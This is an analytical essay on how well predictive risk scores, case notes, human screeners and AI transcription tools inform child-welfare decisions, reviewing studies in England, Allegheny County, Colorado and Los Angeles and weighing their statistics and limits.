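What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, published a broader test in September 2020. Its director, Michael Sanders, had worked on the earlier research at the Behavioural Insights Team. According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), Clayton, Sanders and colleagues worked with four authorities, and staff at each chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether a child whose case had been closed would return within 12 months and then go on to a child protection plan or into care. Another was whether a family that had finished early help would need statutory services within a year.

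The researchers had three to seven years of data from each authority. They built some models from structured data alone and others from structured data plus the text of social workers' reports and assessments. They also tested models that could learn only from earlier cases, as they would have to in real use. Seven of the eight outcomes were rare, occurring in 2% to 7% of cases, and the other occurred in 17%.

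The researchers decided in advance to count a model as a success if its average precision was above 0.65. None of the 24 models reached that threshold. Ten had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because it mostly reflected cases correctly identified as not at risk.

Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. At those rates, in 1,000 cases with 50 children at risk, the models would raise 25 flags, ten of them correct, and miss 40 children. Their accuracy would be 94.5%, slightly below the 95% achieved by always answering "no".

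The models had still learned something, since 40% of the flagged children in this example are at risk, compared with 5% of all the children. The success threshold of 0.65 was demanding for events this rare. A random ranking would score between about 0.02 and 0.17, so a model could do much better than chance and still fail. The researchers considered the threshold low because they would want a higher score before anyone used a model in practice. How much it matters that a model falls short depends on how it is used. Giving the 25 flagged cases a second look would be a fairly good use of a supervisor's time. But the researchers worried most that a social worker might drop a valid concern because the model had not flagged the child, and that worry is justified because the model misses 40 of the 50 children at risk.

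Error rates are easy to misreport. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page against predictive systems, attributes what appear to be the What Works figures to a different piece of research. It also misstates the finding that six out of ten flags were wrong, claiming instead that the best model flagged three out of five children who did not need help. In the example above, that rate would produce 570 false alarms instead of 15.

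Adding text improved some of the models and made others worse. Sanders told Community Care that he was surprised, because his earlier work in a single borough had found quite a big benefit. He thought text was especially likely to change over time as authorities replaced their software, adopted new ways of working and lost staff. His explanation fits the 2017 result, where the most useful signal was a writing habit. It also fits the researchers' finding that older data would probably not help, although more cases might improve just over half of the models. The rarity of the outcomes may also explain part of the difference, since 11% of the closed cases in the 2017 project came back and became serious.

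### Ratings and notes at an American agency

Moon and colleagues compared structured assessments with notes more directly. They used the records of 277 families from a child welfare agency in the Midwest that tries to reunite children with their parents. The families had left the service between November 2018 and March 2022. The structured assessments were the North Carolina scale and the Adult Adolescent Parenting Inventory, on which parents rate their own attitudes. The researchers reduced each family's notes to 19 numbers, one for each topic a topic model had found. They then trained models to predict whether the child would go home.

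More than 80% of the families were reunited, so a model could do well by always predicting reunification. One model based on the parents' questionnaire did this and was 86.4% accurate. The best ratings model, based on the same questionnaire, was equally accurate but identified 16.7% of the families who were not reunited. The best model based on notes alone was less accurate, at 70.2%, but identified 35.7% of them. The counts behind these percentages, which can be worked out from the published rates and sample sizes, give a different impression from the percentages themselves, which may make notes seem twice as good as ratings at finding the families who matter most.

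| | Best ratings model | Best notes model |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the test | 44 | 84 |
| Not reunited | 6 | 14 |
| Of these, correctly identified (recall) | 1 (16.7%) | 5 (35.7%) |
| Reunited families wrongly flagged | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 16 of 70 (22.9%) |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 70.2% |

The notes model identified more of the families who were not reunited largely because it flagged more families. It flagged 21 of the 84 families and found five of the 14 who were not reunited, while a random pick of 21 would be expected to include three or four. Moon and colleagues point out that random guessing that gave each answer half the time would identify 50% of these families, more than either model, but it would also wrongly flag half of the families who were reunited. The notes model identified five of 14 families and the other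 model one of six, so a single family could change the comparison considerably. The two models were also tested on different sets of families. Combining the notes with the parents' questionnaire did not help, since neither model that used both identified any of the families who were not reunited.

The training data had the same shortage. It included so few families who were not reunited that the researchers generated artificial cases from the real ones until the two outcomes were equally common. This is a standard technique, but it cannot add information that the few real cases did not contain.

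The outcome being predicted is also an official decision. Social workers recommend whether a child should go home, using both the notes and the ratings as evidence, and a court then decides. The researchers counted a family as not reunited if the agency was still working towards reunification while preparing an alternative. A model that predicted these outcomes perfectly might only show that courts' decisions follow the case file. Since the notes help make the case for reunification, it is surprising that they predicted it so poorly.

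The method may explain this result. The notes on a family averaged about 3,300 words after the researchers had removed names, numbers and common words. A topic model ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish a note that a child hit his mother from one that a mother hit her child. Moon and colleagues accept that turning the topics into numbers hid much of the detail. Their study is therefore weak evidence about what a person, or better software, could learn from the same notes.

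But the researchers also found reasons for doubt in the notes themselves. Many entries dealt with voicemails, consent forms, transport and scheduling visits. When social workers drove children to see their parents, some described the children's emotions and others only the logistics. During criminal investigations, social workers wrote that they had left out details because of privacy laws. Moon and colleagues conclude that notes are unsuitable for predicting what will happen to a family and more useful for studying how an agency works. The ratings may also have been biased, because parents usually want their children back and the team's purpose was to reunite families, so both had a reason to give favourable scores.

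### Notes that contradict each other

Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Allegheny model, has given several reasons for leaving notes out. In CELCIS's *Emerging Insights*, a webinar from a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, she said that older software was not very good at using text and that structured data already predicted very well. She also found the notes "sometimes quite incoherent", because one social worker would see signs of mental illness or drug use on a visit to a family and another would report none. She would rather help social workers write better notes than use the current ones for prediction.

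Contradictory notes are a problem for a model that treats each note as a fact. But two honest social workers can disagree because the family's situation changed between visits, or because a parent trusted one of them more, and the disagreement may be worth knowing about. Using only structured data does not avoid the problem, because when an investigator records that an allegation was true, someone has already settled the conflicting accounts and the model receives only the conclusion. Leaving out the notes removes the evidence of disagreement but keeps any mistake made in settling it.

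Developers can also have a practical reason to leave out case notes. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who works with Vaithianathan, said in the webinar that their Los Angeles model uses only structured data because the county does not have access to all the narrative. The model alerts supervisors to about one in ten new investigations. Putnam-Hornstein reported that deaths and near-deaths fell by more than 20% in the three offices that received the alerts during a pilot, compared with 16 that did not. If that result holds up, a model can be useful without any notes. However, the result is reported by the model's own developers, covers few offices and a rare outcome, and reflects the effect of extra supervision as well as the quality of the predictions.

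Putnam-Hornstein also co-wrote a paper that supports using text. *Examining Risks of Racial Biases in NLP Tools for Child Protective Services* (2023), by Field, Coston and colleagues, found that training models on notes as well as administrative data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of removal, according to Moon and colleagues. A model could do this without becoming more accurate, by spreading the same number of mistakes more evenly between Black and white families. One possible explanation is that a note can give the reason for an entry that would otherwise only raise the score. The paper does not settle the argument, because Moon and colleagues also cite it when they warn against basing predictions on individual notes.

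Software can extract facts from social workers' prose quite reliably, at least in clear-cut cases. In *'Big data' and social work*, Coulthard (2021) used it on 5,000 statements that social workers had written for English family courts, and compared the results with ratings by family court lawyers. The software and the lawyers agreed more than 89% of the time in clear-cut cases. Where the text was ambiguous, the software was more consistent than people, but not necessarily right.

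Those facts were less informative than where the child was living at the first hearing. Children already living away from home were seven times more likely than children still with their parents to be placed under an interim care order and to remain in care permanently. Courts may be reluctant to move a child twice, or the children removed early may have been in the most danger. The parents' difficulties, as the software had identified them in the statements, were less clearly connected with the outcome in most of Coulthard's analyses, though neglect was a partial exception for children who were still at home.

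### Language models that read the file

Vaithianathan's point about older software is now much weaker. Language models use word order and context, so they can distinguish "no evidence of drug use" from "evidence of drug use", which can't be done from a list of words alone. Shion Guha, a computer scientist and one of Moon's co-authors, argued for using notes before these tools became common in social work. In a University of Toronto profile, he described decades of social workers' narratives as a vast source of untapped knowledge.

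Guha has since tested AI tools on administrative data and case narratives from child welfare agencies in Ontario, where he says many agencies are under pressure to use products such as ChatGPT or Copilot. He told the CELCIS webinar that the tools were significantly less reliable in the longest and most complex cases. He said help would be most valuable in those cases, because social workers already handle most of the shorter ones well.

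Guha called this a mathematical limit that current models cannot overcome, but his comparison of short and long cases supports only a narrower claim about the tools he tested. Long files are hard because they contain more authors, more contradictions and more changes in a family's circumstances. These difficulties have little to do with mathematics, and a newer model may handle them better. Better software would not resolve his other objection, that such tools often learn how agencies intervene instead of finding hidden harm. The same problem arises when removal is used as a measure of harm.

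A more capable language model also cannot recover what the writer left out. If a manager's notes record only the good news from a supervision meeting, the model will produce a fluent but misleading summary. It may make more use of the kind of evidence found in 2017, where a social worker's doubts showed in the way they justified closing a case. But a model that infers doubt from writing style could also mistake a new recruit's nervousness for concern about the case.

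Moon and colleagues expect that software bought to search or organise notes may later be used to judge families. They mention Augintel, which sells language software for case notes and has published a case study about Allegheny County. Their concern is reasonable, since agencies have already adapted the North Carolina scale to predict risk, though its developers intended it for planning services.

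### Thousands of facts about each child

Before the What Works study, Sanders had suggested that even a much fuller record might not be enough to predict much better. He wrote in The MJ's *talk about machine learning* that social workers pick up tone, inflection and context that would be hard to capture "in even the richest dataset". If the problem is instead that agencies record too little, a much fuller record should predict much better.

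In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers in 160 teams tried to predict six later outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, using data from an American study. The study had followed the children of more than 4,000 families from birth and collected almost 13,000 pieces of information on each child. Rights for Children quotes the organisers, Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who concluded that the best predictions were "only slightly better than those from a simple benchmark model".

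The result gives strong reason to doubt that a longer form would fix a poor score. It is less informative about abuse, which was not one of the outcomes, and about case notes, since the data came from a research study, not social workers' files. It also does not show why the predictions failed. Important facts about the families may have been missing even from 13,000 answers, or the outcomes may have depended on events that had not yet happened. A social worker who knew a family well might have supplied a missing fact, but could not have known that a parent would lose a job three years later.

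Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Interviews like these can uncover things that no survey asked about, but everyone already knows how the child's life turned out, which makes it easy to find a reason. A helpful neighbour might explain why one teenager did better at school than the models predicted. To find out whether a question about neighbours would have improved the predictions, researchers would also have to count the teenagers who had such a neighbour and did badly.

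## Whether workers supply what the score leaves out

When critics say that predictive risk models leave out information, agencies that use them often reply that a person makes the final decision. A hotline screener has heard the caller, and a social worker has been inside the house, so they can add what the score lacks. This works only if they know something that the data omit and that helps predict what will happen to the child. They must also use that knowledge to correct more of the score's mistakes than they add.

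Someone can know a great deal and still fail on that last condition. Let s be the score expressed as a probability, a the amount by which a worker adjusts it, and Y, as before, the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none). The adjustment changes the expected squared error by

E[(Y - s - a)²] - E[(Y - s)²] = E[a²] - 2E[a(Y - s)]

If the result is negative, the worker has improved on the score. This happens when she tends to adjust upwards where the score was too low and downwards where it was too high, by enough to outweigh E[a²], which any adjustment increases. Suppose a model gives 40% to a group of families, half of whom have a true risk of 50% and half 30%. A social worker who can tell the two halves apart, and forecasts 50% and 30%, reduces the mean squared error by 0.01. If her forecasts also swing ten percentage points up or down at random, perhaps because she is tired, she will forecast 60%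 or 40% for the first half and 40% or 20% for the second. She is still right on average about each half, but her error is now no lower than the model's.

Research in other fields gives some reason to doubt that workers supply what the score leaves out. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites decades of studies in which statistical models predicted better than human experts, including a review of 56 years of research on clinical judgement. It adds that people who see a model's prediction often decide no better than people who don't. After judges in Kentucky began to see a risk score in bail cases, the racial gap in jailing grew, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. A social worker who has visited a family several times may have more to add than a judge at a bail hearing, so it matters what information each person had that the model lacked.

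### Twelve written referrals

In an English study, *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, Wilkins and Benett (2025) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 anonymised referrals that a single authority had received in 2020. The software and the social workers read the same text. In one referral, a mental health nurse wrote about an 11-year-old called Aadesh, whose uncle used drugs in the family home and whose mother was too frightened to ask him to leave. Participants estimated how likely the authority was to assess the child, make a protection plan or take him into care. They also answered questions about whether a father would be arrested or a child's school attendance would improve.

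The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the possible answers to a question. It runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right answer, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one. The social workers averaged 0.49 and ChatGPT 0.42. Under the paper's formula, a guesser who spread the probability evenly over each question's options would average 0.6, so neither did much better than guessing. The paper's worked example uses a different calculation, which would give the guesser 0.75.

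The difference between ChatGPT and the social workers could be due to chance (p = 0.065). The 581 participants add less certainty than they seem to, because the published figures imply that the test compared 17 averages on each side, not ChatGPT with each individual. Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, but their table shows a tie on one of those 11, at 0.34. That row must contain an error, because it gives the best individual social worker a score of 0.40, which is worse than the average.

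The best social worker overall scored 0.22, about half ChatGPT's error, but that score may not show what an expert can achieve. The 581 participants made 21,193 judgements, or about 36 each, and a full set would have needed at least 60. Many of them must have answered only some of the questions, and the best scorer may have been lucky with a few easy referrals.

Averaging individual scores also makes social workers look worse than they might be as a group. Suppose one says there is a 90% chance of a further referral, another says 30%, and the referral happens. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, which average 0.50. If they had met and settled on 60%, they would have scored 0.32. Social workers in England often make their bigger decisions together, so a pooled forecast would have been a fairer comparison.

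None of the participants had met the families, so the study did not test what a visit adds. It is evidence against the idea that experience lets a social worker get much more from a written referral than software can. ChatGPT had probably never been trained on formal social care records, and the version tested, 3.5, is now several generations old. But many of the questions were about what officials in one authority would do next, so a social worker from elsewhere could understand Aadesh's situation well and still misjudge how readily that authority called a strategy meeting.

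### Looking for knowledge outside the record

To test whether a social worker knows something the data lack, a researcher can look for pairs of cases with identical records that she judged differently, and keep only the pairs in which one child later came to harm and the other did not. If she knew nothing beyond the record, she would have been more worried about the harmed child in about half the pairs. If she was more worried about the harmed child in 62 out of 100 pairs, she probably did know something, because luck alone would produce a result at least that good only about once in a hundred tries.

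Passing this test would show only that her judgement has something to add to the model, not that she should replace it. The two cases in each pair share a record, so the test does not measure how well she weighs the recorded facts, which models tend to do better than people.

The test is hard to run. With hundreds of inputs, few records are identical, so the researcher must accept near matches, and the social worker may then get credit for noticing a difference that was already in the data. Her judgement also affects what happens next. A visit may prevent the harm she feared, which makes her look wrong, or lead to a removal, which makes her look right. A computer fault in Pittsburgh and a randomised trial in Colorado each made it possible to avoid some of these problems.

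### When the Allegheny score was wrong

In the first version of the Allegheny tool, a database error set some inputs to zero when the software calculated scores during calls. Most of the scores that screeners saw were right or nearly right, but some were much too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used corrected scores to see whether screeners had followed the faulty ones.

If screeners had simply followed the displayed score, two calls that both showed a 13 would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever their correct scores. Among calls that showed 11 to 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others.

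Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly spotted them only at the top of the scale, where the software called for an investigation and a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls marked this way, and 57% of the calls marked this way by mistake.

This is good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they supplied unrecorded information, because the facts missing from the score were still in the county's database. Screeners could look up a family's earlier cases and see what the software had counted as zero. These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether staff trained with a score would check as carefully.

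Screeners may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. Calls about families with long histories may tend to be more alarming. A screener who ignored the score and went by the call would then investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, without knowing about the error.

The score changed some decisions. Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score put them in the top group. It is less clear whether decisions improved. The share of investigations that led the county to accept a family for services rose from 18% to 21%, but Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) found that the tool and the policies around it may have slightly reduced one measure of accuracy.

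### Racial disparities with and without screeners

Another group of researchers asked what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had made the decisions alone. After they published an answer in 2022, the county sent them a corrected data set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with the new data. The table gives the share of children investigated, among calls where screeners had a choice. The last row is calculated from the researchers' counts of children at each risk level.

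| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, investigating every high-risk score | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, investigating only the top group | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that screeners reduced the disparity the tool would have produced. The figures support this, but the gap was already 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so screeners may mostly have carried on as before. The size of the reduction also depends on which scores are assumed to lead to an investigation. If every high-risk score did, 58% of all the children would be investigated, more than under the screeners' decisions. With the stricter cut-off, the tool's gap is smaller, though still larger than the screeners'.

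A smaller gap does not show whether screeners used better information. They could narrow it by noticing that a caller had a grudge against a Black family, or by overlooking real danger to a Black child. Comparing accuracy might help distinguish these cases, but the result changed with the data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it counts a decision as right when it agrees with what the tool was built to predict, and screeners are trying to do something else.

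Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool more credit. They compared how outcomes changed over time in different groups and found that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening decisions, case openings and removals. Two of the three researchers helped develop it.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

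In Larimer County, Colorado, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which new reports to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. The software showed the teams a risk score for randomly chosen households and withheld it for the others. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the current report. Teams heard the account of the call before they looked at the score, which they were free to ignore.

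Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to see whether children did better. They counted six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after the report, and combined them into an index of harm.

| Outcome | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | -0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 per child | -13% | 0.112 |
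| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 per child | -21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 per child | -12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 per child | -44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 per child | -34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 per child | -16% | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | -60% | 0.004 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but no single decrease is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the index that combines them is only just significant. The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them, and a simple count of visits gave a p-value of 0.10. The most striking result, the decrease among the worst-affected children, amounts to about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned that comparison before the trial. They found no clear effect on new reports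 or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

The score did not lead teams to investigate more families or to favour children with high scores, but they seem to have chosen better whom to investigate in some other way. Randomisation allows a test of this because it made the two groups of children alike at the start, and the agency left about 70% of each group uninvestigated. Among the uninvestigated children, the harm index was later 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. If this difference is real, the most likely explanation is that teams with scores had become better at judging which children they could safely leave alone. Among the investigated children, investigators found injuries in about 11% with the score and 6% without it.

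Grimon and Mills think the score drew attention to information it did not contain. It summarised years of records in one number, which may have left the team more time to consider what the caller had said and whether something in the family had changed. Two findings fit this explanation. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Teams with the score were also more likely to write words such as "new" and "prior" and to mention siblings or custody, by about four percentage points in each case.

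The evidence from the notes is fairly weak. A team that has just looked at a score based on a family's history is likely to write "history" more often, whether or not it thinks harder about the current report. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any score would have reminded teams to consider the past. If so, little of the benefit would come from the model's accuracy.

The researchers argue that people and software together did better than either would have done alone. The trial tested only people with and without the score, because the law did not allow the tool to decide by itself. To estimate how the tool would have done alone, the researchers imagined a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, and made assumptions that favoured it. People with the score still did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule was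 also a weak basis for comparison, because it would pass over a child with no history even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which Colorado law requires the county to investigate.

The February 2026 version of the paper corrects some earlier results. After the researchers removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting where nobody consulted the tool, an apparent change in how teams responded to high scores disappeared. They also found that a software problem had made the reduction in health disparities between groups look highly significant when it is not. A finding that teams with the score investigated far fewer low-scoring Black children depends on a sample with only 170 Black children in total.

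Neither author developed the tool, but the trial is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who build such models. An evaluation of a similar tool at another agency might have provided a check, but according to Grimon and Mills, it could not detect effects on children because Covid disrupted it and it used a different method of randomising.

### Alerts to supervisors in Los Angeles

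Los Angeles County uses a score later, after it has decided to investigate. Its model uses 292 recorded items to predict removal within two years. Since August 2021, supervisors in the three pilot offices have received an alert when a new investigation scores in the top tenth and involves a child aged ten or under. The alert is a request for closer supervision and does not prescribe the social worker's conclusion.

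A July 2026 addendum in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by the developers Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), reports a 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths. The developers compared high-risk investigations in the pilot offices with similar ones elsewhere and call the difference statistically significant. LA County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) gives the period as August 2021 to December 2023 and reports that racial disparities did not increase.

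Neither document states how many children died or nearly died, or gives a confidence interval. A fall of 23% could mean 77 cases instead of an expected 100, or 10 instead of an expected 13, and the second could easily be due to chance. Statistical significance makes such small numbers unlikely, but only if each family counts as independent evidence. Families served by the same office share its managers, and often the same police and hospitals. In that respect, the study is closer to comparing three offices with sixteen than to comparing thousands of families with thousands of others.

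How the county chose the three offices also matters, and the addendum does not explain it. When the county later picked offices for another use of the model, it considered "leadership readiness" among other things. If it did the same in 2021, the pilot offices may have had unusually capable managers. If it chose offices with unusually many recent deaths, deaths there would probably have fallen anyway. The county has since extended the alerts in stages, reaching 18 offices by April 2026 and adding the last in June. Researchers could get better evidence than the original comparison provides by comparing offices that already had the alerts with those that were still waiting.

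The addendum also makes an elementary mistake in saying that the model classified 83% of test cases correctly because its AUC was 0.83. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly. The mistake does not affect the result on deaths, but it may mislead supervisors about how far to trust an alert.

If the fall is real, the alerts probably worked by getting people to find out more. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that in pilot offices the flagged families had more contact with staff on average, and that staff consulted more people who knew them. GCN (2022) reported an early claim by the county that investigations had fewer errors and fewer missed assessments. A score based only on old records can help in this way because staff can use it to decide where to spend extra time, and can then ask a neighbour, for example, about things the records leave out.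 In the developers' data, 57% of children in the top tenth entered foster care within two years, compared with 8% of the others. A supervisor who took a second look at 100 children from the top tenth would therefore reach about 57 who later entered foster care, compared with about 13 if the 100 were chosen at random.

The same effect could harm families without an alert. About 59% of the children who later entered foster care were outside the top tenth. If supervisors spend more time on flagged cases without working longer hours, they will have less time for the other cases, which include most of the children who later enter care. An evaluation limited to high-risk investigations would miss any such harm.

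### Low scores and what callers said

In July 2025 Los Angeles also began using low scores, at offices in Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance. The software picks out new investigations that supervisors might be able to close without a visit. The family must score in the bottom half and meet several other conditions, including having no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Over five months the software flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations. Before deciding whether to close a flagged investigation without a visit, staff read the hotline's account of the call and check the family's history. In two of the offices, they also telephone people such as the original caller.

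When Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues interviewed staff that October, all three offices described the same problem. The software sometimes flagged a neglect report as low-scoring even though the account of the call described circumstances that plainly needed investigation. Typically the family had little history with the agency, so the model had little information to use. This is direct evidence that workers see relevant things that a score leaves out. But somebody had written down the caller's account, so the information the workers added was already in the case record, although the model didn't use it. Software that could read the account might catch some of these cases.

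The process depends on staff having time to read and make phone calls, and the offices were short of time. Alerts arrived the day after the report, when a social worker might already have contacted the family. In the two offices with weekly meetings, the person preparing a case usually had one day to gather information. At first, social workers got no credit for this work, and if the team closed a case, its social worker went straight back into the queue for new ones. Torrance now gives credit when a case closes. Because this creates an incentive to close cases, supervisors there check each case before it goes forward.

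People who disagree with a low score are not always right. Before the new process began, the county reviewed 40 reports about Black families that the hotline had sent for investigation despite low scores. It chose only reports in which the investigator had confirmed no allegation and opened no case. The reviewers still judged the decisions to investigate appropriate, because many of the families needed follow-up and services. Many of the reports involved domestic violence, and the reviewers may have seen a need that neither the score nor the investigation's formal outcome reflected. As county staff, they may also have been reluctant to say that the county had investigated families without good reason. A three-month monitoring exercise, which the county planned to start in May 2026, may help settle this by tracking whether children in flagged cases come back to the agency's attention after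 staff close the case or go ahead with a visit.

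## AI tools that write the record

Staff in Los Angeles could correct some misleadingly low scores because the hotline's records included what callers said. If many of the problems come from what nobody writes down, software that captures a whole conversation looks like a remedy. Transcription tools record a visit or meeting, transcribe it and draft a case note. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025) explains that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, have made speech recognition far more accurate and flexible.

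In the 2023 British interviews by Wassall and colleagues, some participants expected the tools to save them hours every week. Others said that transcripts leave out tone and feeling, and that families chat less when they are being recorded. Most participants were making predictions, but by 2025 enough social workers had used the tools for researchers to ask what had happened.

### From speech to saved note

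An invented example shows what can change along the way. A social worker asks a mother how her son gets on with his uncle.

| Step | What exists at this point |
|---|---|
| The visit | The mother glances at the door, waits several seconds and says, "He's fine with him, mostly." |
| Audio | A long pause, then the words |
| Transcript | "He's fine with him, mostly." |
| Template | An instruction to summarise family relationships |
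| Draft note | "Mother reports that her son has a positive relationship with his uncle." |
| Saved record | The same sentence, unless the social worker corrects it |

The audio, usually recorded by a phone on the table, cannot capture the mother's glance, or the smell and the blocked bedroom in John's house. Noise can also make recordings poor. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, said this happens in hospital wards and when large families talk over one another. He was speaking at CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

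Speech recognition then reduces the sound to words. It often gets names wrong and can do worse with speech impediments or accents. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) adds that language support works best in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. A family that speaks a less common language may therefore get a worse record. Any mistake in the transcript carries over into the later steps.

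The template determines what kind of document the software writes. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, told CELCIS that Magic Notes' general meeting template keeps remarks about the weather and the football, while the template for formal supervision removes them. His council gave the supplier 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to imitate. Somebody therefore decides what is relevant before the conversation starts, much as the designers of the ICS did when they chose its text boxes. One social worker complained that a draft mentioned things like pets when the important issue was the parents' distressing arguments. But in John's house the family's two dogs had kept the social worker out of the kitchen for a week, so always leaving out pets would sometimes remove evidence from the record.

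A language model writes the draft by repeatedly predicting the next words from the transcript and the template. This procedure does not guarantee that each sentence has a source in the conversation. In the example, the model turned a hedged answer into a reassuring one without inventing anything outright.

Morgan calls the tool a Dictaphone and a typist. That describes the transcript well, but it describes the draft poorly because the tool, unlike a typist, chooses what to leave out. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes an argument that similar tools in medicine behave more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer.

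The social worker then edits the draft and pastes it into the case system. In Dumfries and Galloway the software cannot write to that system directly, and Morgan says he would stop using it if it could. Some other authorities are thinking of automating the transfer, which would remove a moment when someone has to look at the note. The supplier deletes the council's transcripts within 90 days, and then nobody can check whether the mother said "mostly". Keeping them longer would create a privacy problem, because the council would hold word-for-word records of private conversations in people's homes.

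Some social workers dictate to the tool from their car after a conversation instead of recording it. A worker can then describe some of what a microphone misses, such as a glance at the door. Dictating may also help her work out why the glance bothered her, as talking on the telephone helped Cook's participants. But the note then depends on what she noticed and remembers, as a handwritten one does.

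### Errors that social workers found

The Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and technical experts. The work covered 17 authorities in England and Scotland and, according to the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026), ran from spring to autumn 2025. Almost all the social workers reported benefits, but even the most enthusiastic had seen errors.

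In the most serious example, a draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted it. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some people spent two minutes checking the draft for glaring mistakes, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Nobody thought that errors remained in their own notes, but several worried about errors in the notes of colleagues, some of whom were presumably just as confident in their own.

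An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because nothing on the page looks odd. To notice it, the social worker has to remember what is missing, perhaps after several more visits. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, adds that a slight but persistent bias may be harder to spot than a plain error.

LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) summarises Rickman's study of gender differences, which found that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. The difference showed in words that signal serious need, such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex". In adult care, a summary that leaves out "unable" could affect how much help someone gets. A social worker reading a woman's summary has no matching summary about a man with the same needs, so careful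 checking may not reveal the problem. The products that councils buy may use models other than Gemma, but the finding is a good reason for councils to test whichever model they use.

These findings do not establish that the tools make records worse. Interviews cannot show how often errors occur, and notes people write themselves also leave out a great deal. Parker thinks responsible use of the tools may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better. A fair test would keep recordings of a sample of visits, have social workers write half the notes with the tool and half without it, and ask independent readers to compare both sets with the recordings. But according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records*, the institute found that councils focus their evaluations on efficiency rather than on the people who receive care.

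Recording may improve the record most in supervision, because the managers Wilkins and colleagues studied mostly left bad news out of their notes. Dumfries and Galloway now uses Magic Notes in supervision meetings. A manager may then have to delete bad news from a draft to leave it out, which is harder to do by accident than failing to write it down. But social workers may admit less while the phone is recording.

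### Where the saved time goes

Estimates of the time saved range widely. Some of the institute's interviewees had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week in his pilot with an adult protection team. He has since trained 1,100 staff and let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. The other 800 might not have the same experience if they had to use it.

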